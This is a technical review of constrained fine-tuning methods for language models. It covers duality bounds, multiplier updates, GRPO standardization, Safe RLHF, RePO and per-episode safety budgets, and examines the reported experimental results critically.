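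Best-of-20 sampling had the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods without fine-tuning, but a model fine-tuned with Safe RLHF did better. In a second evaluation, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-20 responses barely changed with λ. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scorers, so both sets of ratings may have reflected overall quality.

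### A small gap and a large constraint error

The theorems in *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* cover the case where a network takes the place of π_λ. They assume that for every policy, some setting of the network's weights comes within ν of it on every prompt. This applies both to the sum of absolute differences between response probabilities and to the KL divergence from the reference model. If some network policy also meets every limit with slack above Mν, the network's duality gap satisfies

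D_θ* − P_θ* ≤ (M + β + M‖λ‖₁) ν.

M is the largest possible size of a reward or an excess cost, and ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a problem with slightly stricter constraints. The proof follows the same steps as the one for general policies, but the bound has no horizon factor. If M = 10, β = 0.1, ν = 0.01 and the multipliers add up to 1, the gap is at most about 0.2.

A small gap does not guarantee that the trained network meets its limits. For the one-shot method, suppose training finds the network with the highest Lagrangian at the unrestricted problem's optimal multipliers. The paper proves that its expected cost differs from that of the best unrestricted policy by at most

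√(2S (M + β + M‖λ‖₁) ν),

where S is the largest curvature of the dual function and ‖λ‖₁ now refers to those multipliers. This error is proportional to √ν instead of ν, so making it ten times smaller requires a ν that is 100 times smaller.

The paper doesn't give a value for S. Its proof gives the curvature as the variance of the cost divided by β, and a quantity between −M and M has a variance of at most M². With one constraint, S can therefore be as large as M²/β, which is 1,000 here. The proof in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* has the same constant. Huang and colleagues give a smaller one that corresponds to M/β, but this doesn't follow from their formula for the curvature, because a score that is equally likely to be 10 or −10 has a variance of 100, not 10.

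With S = 1,000, the one-shot bound is √402, or about 20. Excess cost lies between −10 and 10, so any two policies differ in excess cost by at most 20 and satisfy the bound automatically. The paper's other bound applies to a network trained with the multipliers that are optimal for that network, which repeated updates are meant to find. This bound is at least twice as large for the same multiplier sum.

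The identity L(π, λ) = D(λ) − β KL(π‖π_λ) gives a second check on the constant. A network whose Lagrangian is 0.2 below the maximum has a KL divergence of 0.2/0.1 = 2 from π_λ. By Pinsker's inequality, the summed absolute difference between two distributions is at most the square root of twice their KL divergence, so here it is at most 2. Multiplying by M gives 20 again.

The square root also follows from this derivation. Some network is within ν of π_λ, so its cost is off by at most Mν, or 0.1. But training maximizes the Lagrangian, which is nearly flat around its maximum, and the network with the highest value may not be the one closest to π_λ. In the two-action example, a policy whose chance of A is off by 0.1 loses only about 0.01 of Lagrangian value.

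The worst case assumes that scores take only their extreme values, but real scores usually vary less. If the standard deviation of the cost among responses to the same prompt is 2, S is 40 and the one-shot bound falls to about 4. That would still be too large for safety targets of a few points. In the worst case, reducing the bound to 1 would require a ν of about 0.000025.

### Whether one network can approximate every policy

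The paper argues that ν should be small because large transformers are universal approximators and fine-tuned models usually stay close to their reference models. Universal approximation cannot support an assumption about every policy and every prompt. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has at most 2^(112 billion) different settings. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion three-token prompts, so there are 2^(33 trillion) policies that give a fixed answer, "yes" or "no", to each of them. To come within ν < 1 of one of these policies, a network has to give that policy's answer a probability above one half on every prompt, so no setting of the weights can be that close to two of them. Because there are far more policies than settings, most of the policies have no network within a distance of less than 1. ν is therefore at least 1, and the bound on the duality gap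 is at least 20 instead of 0.2.

Restricting the assumption to a training set of about 27,000 examples would avoid this counting problem, but then the theorems would not cover new prompts.

The proofs need only a much weaker assumption, because they approximate the reweighted policies π_λ for only a few multipliers, and the approximation would only have to hold on average over prompts. This makes the second argument more relevant. The reference model is itself one of the network's possible policies, and π_λ is close to it when the penalty is strong. With β = 0.1, however, a 1-point advantage in score multiplies a response's odds relative to another by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The safety scores in the paper's experiments span tens of points, so π_λ may be far from the reference model.

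To represent π_λ, the network also has to predict from a partial response how good and how safe the likely continuations are. Token-by-token decoding methods have to approximate the same calculation. Training can build these predictions into the weights, but the parametrization error is then small only if the network learns to make them accurately.

The identity for the Lagrangian could be used to measure the combined error from the network and its training. One can estimate D(λ) from the reference model's responses and L(π, λ) from the fine-tuned model's responses, and the difference is β times the KL divergence of π from π_λ. The estimate of D(λ) would tend to be too low, because a small sample misses rare responses with high scores, but a large measured difference would still be a clear sign that the model had not reached π_λ.

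### Fixed and updated multipliers

The experiments in *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* compare the one-shot method with one that keeps updating the multiplier. Both start from a 7-billion-parameter model based on Alpaca and use the same learned reward and cost models as Huang and colleagues. The constraint requires the average safety score to exceed the reference model's by a target of 3 to 9 points. Both train with DPO for four passes through the data, with β = 0.1. They use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only small additions to them, so they cover a smaller class of policies than training all the weights would.

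The iterated method starts with the one-shot multiplier. Between passes, it uses the current model to generate 64 responses to each of 600 prompts, measures their average safety, and adjusts the multiplier. It then relabels the response pairs using the new combined reward. Training takes about 160 minutes with either the one-shot or the iterated method, and the iterated method's extra measurements add about 150 minutes.

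| Safety target | One-shot: safety gain | Iterated: safety gain | One-shot: helpfulness gain | Iterated: helpfulness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 3.47 | 7.33 | 9.27 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 3.47 | 7.48 | 9.27 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 5.76 | 7.25 | 9.77 |
| 6 | 5.23 | 6.15 | 8.43 | 8.85 |
| 7 | 6.50 | 7.14 | 6.93 | 8.63 |
| 8 | 9.29 | 8.73 | 4.39 | 7.04 |
| 9 | 9.57 | 11.42 | 4.27 | 6.88 |

On average, the iterated method met every target except the target of 4, while the one-shot method met only the two highest. The average distance from the target was 0.74 points for the iterated method and 1.52 for the one-shot method. The paper gives identical iterated results for targets 3 and 4, including the confidence intervals, so one of those rows may be a copying error.

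Updating the multiplier can correct for a trained network that is less safe than the calculation predicted, and the results are consistent with this. But a better multiplier cannot explain the whole improvement. At a target of 5, the iterated model was 3.5 points better on safety and 2.5 points better on helpfulness. If the one-shot model had maximized its own Lagrangian, no other model could have beaten it on both scores without incurring a larger KL penalty. At β = 0.1, the iterated model's KL divergence would have to be at least 25 higher to cancel the gain in helpfulness alone. The scores in the table don't include this penalty, so either a larger penalty or poor one-shot training could explain the difference.

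Unlike the one-shot method, the iterated method also drew new preference labels before each pass, and the published settings for the two differ in batch size and in an option that controls the reference model. A fairer test of the multiplier would repeat the iterated procedure with λ held fixed. The one-shot results also fall well short of those Huang and colleagues obtained with the same starting model and scorers, which suggests the training details matter a lot.

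GPT-4o-mini also tended to rate the iterated models higher at most targets, for both helpfulness and safety. On 100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, it rated their responses safer at all seven targets. The improvement therefore extended beyond the scores used in training, although the judge was another model, not a human.

The theorems don't explain why the iterated method did better, since they give it the weaker of the two bounds. The paper's convergence result for noisy updates and imperfect training doesn't explain it either, because it concerns the best dual value found as the number of rounds grows without limit, whereas these runs had four rounds.

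### Two constraints at once

The paper also tests the iterated method with two constraints, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model already fine-tuned on conversations. Training maximized helpfulness while requiring minimum gains in harmlessness and humour. The experiment covered 14 pairs of targets for these gains, with three passes of training for each pair.

The paper describes the constraints as generally satisfied, but the average scores met both targets in only seven of the 14 runs. In four of the others, the shortfall was within the 95 percent confidence interval. The remaining three runs clearly missed at least one target:

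| Targets: harmlessness, humour | Gains: harmlessness, humour | Helpfulness gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2 | 0.13, 0.04 | 1.11 |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.31, 0.22 | 0.99 |
| 0.3, 1.2 | 0.18, 0.94 | 0.84 |

In all three cases, another model from the same experiment had average scores that met both targets. The model trained for targets of 0.4 and 0.4 gained 0.41 and 0.39, enough for the first two rows. The model trained for targets of 1 and 1 gained 1.08 and 1.21, enough for the third row, although it was slightly less helpful than the reference model. The network could therefore represent policies that met the targets, but training did not find them. With only three passes, the multipliers may not have had time to rise far enough.

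## What constrained fine-tuning experiments show

Most constrained fine-tuning algorithms for language models update the multiplier during training instead of calculating it beforehand. They also rescale rewards and costs in ways the duality theorem doesn't account for, and one common rescaling can stop the multiplier from working.

### Early experiments with learned multipliers

*Safe RLHF* introduced the setup that much later work follows. It fine-tuned Alpaca-7B in three rounds of PPO with one constraint, a limit on the average cost score. Each round used a reward model and a cost model trained on crowdworkers' labels of new responses. The cost model learned both from comparisons of two responses and from labels that marked each response as safe or unsafe. Comparisons alone determine only the differences between scores. The safety labels set the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero,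 which makes a limit on the average score meaningful. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

The policy update does not treat the KL penalty as a fixed part of the objective. It subtracts half of the penalty from the reward, adds the other half to the cost, and divides the combined signal by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't cause huge steps. For a given λ, this amounts to maximizing

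R(π) − λC(π) − (β/2)(1 + λ) KL(π‖π_ref).

The weight on the KL divergence therefore rises with the multiplier λ. With the published β of 0.1, the weight is 0.1 at λ = 1 and 0.3 at λ = 5. If training settled with the cost at its limit, an unrestricted policy would still solve a constrained problem, but the final multiplier would determine how strongly that problem penalized divergence.

According to the crowdworkers, the share of harmful responses to the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent over the three rounds, and human ratings of helpfulness rose. Each round used new labels, and the last two added prompts researchers had written to provoke harmful answers, so the drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone.

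Another experiment compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the learned multiplier. Duality doesn't predict this advantage, because with a KL penalty some fixed weight should give the same policy as the constraint when the policy class is unrestricted. The difference probably comes from the coarse grid of weights or from how training proceeds. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same multiplier update for models that also take images, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed penalty.

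Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints to stop training from raising a reward past the point where higher scores go with worse text. They call this the proxy point. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the intent matched. They used an average of other text metrics in place of human judgment.

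The best-performing version that Moskovitz and colleagues tested minimized the KL divergence from the original model and constrained both rewards to equal their proxy points. A multiplier could then turn negative and push a reward back down. This version had a better final evaluation score than the best of ten runs with fixed weights. It also remained more stable when they trained for three times as long.

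The comparison provides little evidence about multipliers themselves, because the two approaches had different goals. Fixed-weight training keeps raising the rewards, while constrained training aims for reward targets chosen using the evaluation metric. Moving those targets by 10 percent in either direction made the results worse. The fixed-weight baseline also had a learned multiplier, because it automatically adjusted its KL weight to keep the divergence near a limit.

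Moskovitz and colleagues report that noise and the changing policy made the multiplier updates unstable. They responded with several practical changes:

- They passed each multiplier through an S-shaped curve to keep it within fixed bounds.
- They used little or no momentum, because multipliers otherwise stayed high for too long after the policy had met its constraints.
- They measured violations from observed rewards instead of the critic's estimates, which were inaccurate early in training.

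A version that maximized both rewards while capping them still performed poorly, which the researchers attribute to instability. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements the method with a learned reward model. It reports that the S-shaped curve slowed the multipliers too much, and replaces it with simple clipping.

### How group standardization hides the multiplier

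GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces the response. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division interferes with learned multipliers.

Suppose a response has reward R and costs C₁, C₂ and so on. The obvious approach is to combine them first,

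S = λ_R R − Σ λ_k C_k,

where λ_R is the weight on the reward, and then standardize S. Let σ_R, σ_k and σ_S be the standard deviations of R, C_k and S within the group, and let Z_R and Z_k be the reward and costs after standardizing each one separately. Since R differs from its average by σ_R Z_R, and C_k from its average by σ_k Z_k, the advantage is

A = (λ_R σ_R/σ_S) Z_R − Σ (λ_k σ_k/σ_S) Z_k.

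The effective weight on cost k is therefore λ_k σ_k/σ_S instead of λ_k. Because σ_S depends on all the multipliers, changing any multiplier changes every effective weight.

This can be a serious problem in the two-action example, such as when half of a group's responses are A (reward 1, cost 1), the other half are B (reward 0, cost 0), and λ_R is 1.

| λ | σ_S | Effective weight on reward | Effective weight on cost | Advantage of A, combining first | Advantage of A, standardizing first |
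|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.05 | 10 | 11 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

At λ = 0.9, A's reward barely outweighs its penalty, but training reinforces A as strongly as if there were no penalty. Just above λ = 1, training discourages A just as strongly, so the multiplier determines the direction of the update but not its size.

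With several constraints, raising one multiplier also reduces the effective weights of the other constraints. Suppose the reward, a harm cost and a formatting cost are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If λ_R and both multipliers are 1, the effective weights are 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33. Raising only the harm multiplier to 4 changes them to 0.24, 0.96 and 0.12, so training enforces correct formatting about a third as strongly as before.

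Within a single group, all the weights have the same divisor, so it changes the length of the group's update but not its direction. In the example, the reward's weight is twice the formatting weight both before and after. Girgis and colleagues describe the effect as a change in the relative weighting of the other terms, which isn't quite right within a single group.

The balance between reward and harm shifts when training adds up updates from different groups. Suppose only the reward varies on half of the prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and only the harm cost varies on the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Standardization multiplies a unit of reward by 2 and a unit of harm by 10 for any positive multiplier λ, so a unit of harm gets five times the weight of a unit of reward whether λ is 0.001 or 100.

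The remedy is to standardize the reward and each cost separately and only then combine them:

A = λ_R Z_R − Σ λ_k Z_k.

In the two-action example, the advantage of A becomes 1 − λ, so it shrinks smoothly as λ approaches 1. In the example with two kinds of prompts, harm becomes 5λ times as important as reward, so the multiplier again controls the trade-off between them. Girgis and colleagues also make λ_R and all the λ_k add up to 1. Raising one weight therefore still lowers the others, but the ratio λ_k/λ_R acts as an ordinary multiplier and can be as large as necessary. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses separate standardization for models that turn images and instructions into robot actions.

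### Tests on a grid, on roads and on arithmetic

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two orders of operation by training a small network on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent had to reach a goal while keeping two rates, stepping on lava and running low on battery, at or below 1 percent. When they combined the signals before standardizing them, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. With separate standardization, the rates rose towards the permitted 1 percent, and results varied less across five runs.

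Girgis and colleagues also tested fixed weights. When they combined the reward and costs before standardizing, even a lava weight of 0.01 reduced lava visits almost to their minimum. When they standardized each separately, lava visits responded gradually to the weight. The sparse reward probably explains the difference. If no episode in a group reaches the goal, only the costs vary, so standardizing the combined signal scales even a tiny penalty up to full strength.

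The driving experiment used a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model that plans a car's path. Three constraints required it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay inside the drivable area and drive in the correct direction, each in 99 percent of cases. The overall score in the table combines compliance, progress and comfort.

| Method | No at-fault collision | Inside drivable area | Correct direction | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes |
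|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Constrained GRPO, combining first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardizing first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with learned multipliers | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

The percentages are for real scenes. Standardizing separately gave better results than combining first in every column, but narrowly missed the direction target and clearly missed the other two. PPO, which needs a separately trained critic, did better on collisions and on the synthetic scenes. Four GRPO runs with fixed weights scored between 0.445 and 0.623 overall on the real scenes, worse than the model before reinforcement learning. However, Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of weights.

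The training curves show the multiplier losing its influence on training. When Girgis and colleagues combined the main reward and the constraint before standardizing, compliance with the drivable-area rule stayed below 99 percent throughout, even after the rule's multiplier had risen almost to its maximum. The car's progress along the route kept improving for much of the run, although the weight on the main reward had fallen almost to zero. Standardization can also cause this, because when all the planned paths in a group stay inside the area, or all leave it, the constraint contributes nothing and progress can dominate even when its weight is tiny.

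In the third experiment, models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters solved grade-school arithmetic problems. The objective was to give short answers, with constraints on correctness, formatting and whether the final answer was an integer. The table shows the share of correct answers on test problems.

| Parameters | Required in training | Combining first | Standardizing first | PPO with learned multipliers |
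|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

The largest model averaged 120 tokens per answer when the signals were combined before standardization and 257 when they were standardized separately. This again fits the explanation that when every answer in a group is correct, only length varies, so training on the combined signal pushes for shorter answers at full strength.

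Girgis and colleagues report that the models met the correctness targets on the training problems. On test problems, the models trained with separate standardization fell short of those targets by 3.8, 9.8 and 6.3 percentage points.

### What the corrected update optimizes

Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that separate standardization does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. Within each group, it changes the price of a unit of cost from λ_k/λ_R to

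(λ_k/λ_R) × (σ_R/σ_k).

If σ_R/σ_k were the same for all prompts, the multiplier could absorb this factor. Suppose instead that σ_R is 0.5 and σ_k is 0.1 on one prompt, and these values are swapped on another. The update then penalizes harm, relative to reward, 25 times as heavily on the first prompt as on the second. An unrestricted optimal policy must give harm the same weight relative to reward on all prompts, because otherwise it could increase its reward by shifting some of the permitted harm from one prompt to another. Training with the corrected update can therefore meet the limit but achieve less than the best possible reward.

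If costs are either 0 or 1 and a response to some prompt is harmful with probability p, the standard deviation of the cost is √(p(1 − p)). With large groups, dividing by this amount makes training reduce the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts instead of the average of p. A policy that is harmful 2 percent of the time on every prompt scores 0.284 on this new objective. A policy that is harmful 4 percent of the time on half of the prompts and never on the rest has the same average harm but scores 0.201. If the two policies have equal rewards, the original Lagrangian treats them alike, but the corrected update favours the second, which concentrates the harm.

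This penalty isn't convex in the response probabilities, so the duality theorem doesn't cover the corrected update, even for unrestricted policies. The multiplier update still uses the true average cost, so a run that settles with a constraint active should meet its limit on the training prompts. But the theorem no longer guarantees that the reward is near its constrained optimum.

Combining first is more faithful to the Lagrangian in this respect. With large groups and small steps, each group's update still raises the Lagrangian for its own prompt. But a policy that shares its weights across prompts has to balance these updates, and the multiplier may be unable to control their relative strength. In these experiments, a working multiplier mattered more than the right objective.

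### An optimistic method for language models

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* addresses the cycles that can keep the final policy from settling. In each round, the method predicts the next policy and multiplier. It then updates the actual policy using the predicted multiplier, and the actual multiplier using the predicted policy.

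The paper proves that the final policy and multiplier converge to the optimum for unrestricted policies with a KL penalty. The sum of the policy's KL distance and the squared multiplier error has an upper bound that shrinks by a constant factor ρ each round. The proof assumes exact averages, bounded rewards, strict feasibility and a reference model that gives every response at least some minimum probability.

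For networks, the bound includes an extra error that longer training does not remove. It comes from noisy and approximate policy updates and can accumulate to 2/(1 − ρ) times the error term for a single round, or 200 times if ρ = 0.99. According to the paper, this error vanishes as the updates become exact, but that cannot be true for every network. The method is supposed to approach a saddle point, where the policy and the multiplier are best responses to each other, and no saddle point exists if the network's policies have a duality gap.

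The paper's small test has two actions, and the policy may choose the rewarded one at most 30 percent of the time, which is how often the reference model already chooses it. The KL weight is 0.05. With step sizes of 0.6, the optimistic method converges and the standard one does not. The standard method's failure depends on those large steps. Near the optimum, even simultaneous standard updates become stable when both step sizes are below about 0.24, because the KL penalty damps their cycling.

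The larger test fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model as *Safe RLHF* under one constraint, using that project's reward and cost models. The tested algorithm was simpler than the one in the theorem because it updated the policy with ordinary PPO and used an optimistic update only for the multiplier. The resulting policy met the safety constraint and had higher average helpfulness and safety scores than the one trained with the standard method.

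The experimenters chose step sizes to make the standard method unstable. Their policy learning rate was about five times that of *Safe RLHF*, and their multiplier step size was 12 to 50 times as large. The result shows that optimism makes training more tolerant of badly chosen step sizes, but not that it outperforms a well-tuned standard method. The evaluation also used the same scorers as training.

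### Costs that a program can measure

A learned cost model can give the wrong overall harm rate even if it ranks responses correctly. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) examines this problem in vision-language models. If the cost model's measured harm rate is 3 percentage points too high, a 5 percent limit forces the true rate down to 2 percent. If the measured rate is 6 points too high, no policy can meet the limit, and the multiplier keeps rising.

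The paper's method corrects the scorer using a few hundred labeled responses and keeps the multiplier from cancelling during standardization. Harm on held-out prompts was 4.8 percent, versus 8.9 percent for ordinary GRPO, and was lower in every run. However, the same language model labeled the responses for both the correction and the evaluation, so the test would miss any error in how that model labels harm.

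Programs can measure some costs without this kind of error, including all five conditions in *ConstrainedSQL*. Chen and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on only 5,000 examples and compared them with SQL-R1, which uses a hand-designed reward. The table shows the percentage of queries that returned the right result. The SQL-R1 figures come from Chen and colleagues' own reproduction.

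| Test set | SQL-R1, 3 billion | ConstrainedSQL, 3 billion | SQL-R1, 7 billion | ConstrainedSQL, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, development set | 79.3 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 85.2 |
| Spider, test set | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 86.7 |
| BIRD, development set | 51.3 | 55.0 | 60.9 | 61.9 |

SQL-R1's own developers reported 63.1 percent on BIRD for the larger model, higher than the constrained model's 61.9 percent. The models were also trained with different rewards and different methods of combining signals, so the comparison can't show how much the learned multipliers contributed. A run with the same six signals and fixed weights would isolate the multipliers' effect.

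Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the duality gap that is proportional to the parametrization error ν, like the bound for KL-regularized training in the previous section. The theorem assumes strict feasibility, which here means that some network policy must exceed every 95 percent requirement by more than ν, so ν has to be below 0.05. But for models of this size, ν is at least 1 by the counting argument from the previous section, so the theorem doesn't explain the good results.

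Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, constrain the average length of a response, which is even easier to measure. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems, with correctness as the reward and a budget of B tokens. Using the ordinary Lagrangian cost, (L − B)/B for a response of length L, caused responses to collapse to extremely short, useless text early in training.

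Liu and colleagues address this by setting the cost to zero for any response within the budget when they update the policy. The multiplier update still uses the unmodified average length, so the two updates no longer come from the same Lagrangian. They prove that, with exact updates, the loss of reward is at most the final multiplier times the optimal policy's average clipped cost. For example, suppose the budget B is 2,000 tokens and the best policy uses 1,000 tokens on easy problems and 3,000 on equally common hard ones. Its average clipped cost is 0.25, so with a final multiplier of 0.3 the loss is at most 0.075. Their general bound, B divided by the maximum length, is much weaker. With a maximum of about 4,000 tokens, it allows accuracy to fall by 50 percentage points.

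Clipping may work partly because it avoids the standardization problem. Liu and colleagues combine reward and cost before standardizing. When all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, the ordinary cost makes training favour the shortest one at full strength, however small the multiplier. Clipping removes this incentive when the whole group is within budget. Training with the ordinary cost, but standardizing reward and cost separately, would show whether the cost or the order of operations caused the collapse.

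On four mathematics benchmarks, a budget of 2,000 tokens reduced the first model's average response from 5,176 to 2,462 tokens, while its accuracy fell only from 51.1 to 50.3 percent. A method with a fixed length penalty reached 47.2 percent accuracy and averaged 3,277 tokens. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, the second model's average response fell from 9,940 to 2,914 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 46.7 to 44.6 percent.

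Both averages exceed the budget, although average length stayed near it during training. The first model had a budget of 1,000 tokens but averaged 1,643 in the evaluation. Some excess is unsurprising because the evaluation used different problems and allowed much longer responses than training did. But the excess shows that measuring the length of each response exactly does not ensure that a limit imposed in training will hold elsewhere.

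### Model sizes and frontier use

The experiments cover a narrow range of models and mostly use few constraints.

| Experiment | Model size | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | 7 billion | 1 |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | GPT-2 | 2 |
| Girgis and colleagues, grid | Small network | 2 |
| Girgis and colleagues, driving | 3 billion | 3 |
| Girgis and colleagues, arithmetic | 1.5, 3 and 7 billion | 3 |
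| Optimistic primal-dual method | 7 billion | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | 3 and 7 billion | 5 |
| Liu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 1 |

None of these experiments trained a frontier model. They leave open whether learned multipliers work well at that scale, and whether any leading laboratory uses them to train its released models.

A larger network may be able to represent better constrained policies, but it would still face the cancellation in GRPO, which follows from the arithmetic of standardization, and noise in the measured harm rate, which depends on the number of responses and how often they are harmful. Girgis and colleagues also warn that one infeasible constraint can stall progress on the others, a problem that can't be seen in the single-constraint experiments. When the weights add up to 1, the infeasible constraint's multiplier keeps rising and takes weight away from the reward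 and every other constraint.

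## What a satisfied average constraint leaves open

Strong duality concerns the constraint as the designer wrote it. In language-model fine-tuning, that constraint usually limits the average cost score over all prompts. A model can meet this limit and still give some users dangerous answers.

Suppose a cost model gives negative scores to safe responses and positive scores to harmful ones, as in *Safe RLHF*, and the average score may not exceed 0. A language model answers 950 of 1,000 prompts safely, scoring −10 each time, and gives dangerous answers to the other 50, scoring 20 each time. The average is −8.5, well within the limit. Up to a third of the model's answers could be dangerous without the average exceeding 0. If its safe answers became more cautious and scored −20, that share could rise to half.

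Better optimization doesn't prevent this trade, because it is part of the optimum. At a multiplier of 0.1, replacing a refusal that scores −10 on the constraint with a dangerous answer that scores 20 lowers the Lagrangian by 3, before counting any difference in reward. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy therefore gives the dangerous answer wherever its reward is more than 3 points higher than the refusal's.

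Scoring each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not prevents this kind of offsetting, because no score is negative and the average is the share of harmful answers. But the harmful answers can still all be on one topic or go to one group of users, and a mild insult counts as much as instructions for a weapon.

### Penalizing each unsafe response

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this offsetting "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method, RePO, replaces each cost C with its positive part, max(C, 0), before averaging. In the example, the average positive part is 1, because 5 percent of the answers score 20 and the rest count as 0. This average can be zero only if no answer has a positive cost, so requiring it to be zero constrains every answer separately.

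*Certifiable Safe RLHF* averages the excess cost before taking the positive part. The resulting penalty is zero in the example, so it would not discourage the dangerous answers, as it would if the positive part were taken before averaging.

In each training round, RePO samples a batch of responses and uses the cost model's scores to split it into safe and unsafe responses. It reinforces only helpfulness in the safe responses, and combines reward and cost for the unsafe ones using a penalty weight λ. It then raises λ, up to a cap, in proportion to the average positive part of the batch's cost scores, and never lowers it.

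Peng and colleagues expect strong duality to fail for such strict constraints, because they may not satisfy Slater's condition. Slack is impossible here, since an average of non-negative numbers can't be below zero. However, for unrestricted policies with a KL penalty, the duality gap is still zero if the reference model can produce a safe response to every prompt, although no optimal multiplier exists.

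Suppose the constraint in the earlier two-action example with a KL penalty forbids A altogether. Always picking B has a value of −0.805, which comes entirely from the KL penalty, and the dual function approaches this value as λ grows. But at λ = 5 the best policy still picks A 0.13 percent of the time, and no finite λ brings this to zero. A penalty weight that only rises suits this situation, but if the weight is capped, some unsafe responses remain possible.

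The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which uses DPO to train for safety and helpfulness one after the other. Safe RLHF and SACPO both limit the average cost.

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
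| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is a clear example of compensation, because its average cost is almost 7 points below the limit of zero, yet 23 percent of its responses are unsafe according to the same cost model. RePO did better on every safety measure, but it also reached a lower average cost, so a Safe RLHF run with a stricter limit might close part of the gap. For Alpaca, the two alternatives were also models that other researchers had trained and released. The GPT-4 ratings mostly come from different test prompts, so the drop from 96 to 72 percent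 doesn't measure the cost model's error.

Peng and colleagues tested compensation more directly in another experiment, which started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training on the average cost did not reduce the share of unsafe responses, but training with RePO did.

### A budget for every episode

Compensation can also occur between episodes of a longer task. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, prevent it by giving each episode its own safety budget and adding the remaining budget to the state. If the budget starts at d and each step has a cost l, the remaining budget z changes according to

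z ← (z − l)/γ, starting from z = d.

Dividing by the discount factor γ keeps the budget consistent with discounted costs. Once z falls below zero, every further step incurs a large penalty n instead of the task cost. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy without a multiplier.

The theorem uses an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget, so any policy with a positive probability of exceeding it has an infinite expected cost. If an optimal policy has a finite expected cost, it therefore stays within the budget with probability one, or "almost surely". The argument requires non-negative costs, because otherwise an episode could overspend and later recover. In practice the penalty n is finite, so a trained policy only approximates the theorem's policy.

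The budget applies within each episode, whereas the state augmentation method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues guarantees only long-run averages.

In two tasks, Sootla and colleagues compared average costs with the costs that only 1 percent of episodes exceed. In Reacher, a robot arm has to avoid a region, and the budget is 10. In the other, a small robot has to reach a goal past a hazard, and the budget is 20.

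| Method | Reacher: mean | Reacher: 99th percentile | Goal task: mean | Goal task: 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 18.15 | 19.36 | 16.18 | 55.08 |
| Lagrangian | 6.44 | 14.85 | 19.21 | 55.05 |
| PID Lagrangian | 5.68 | 10.94 | 18.24 | 59.78 |
| Lagrangian, limit on worst episodes | 7.81 | 17.41 | 0.93 | 33.02 |
| Sauté RL | 4.51 | 9.12 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

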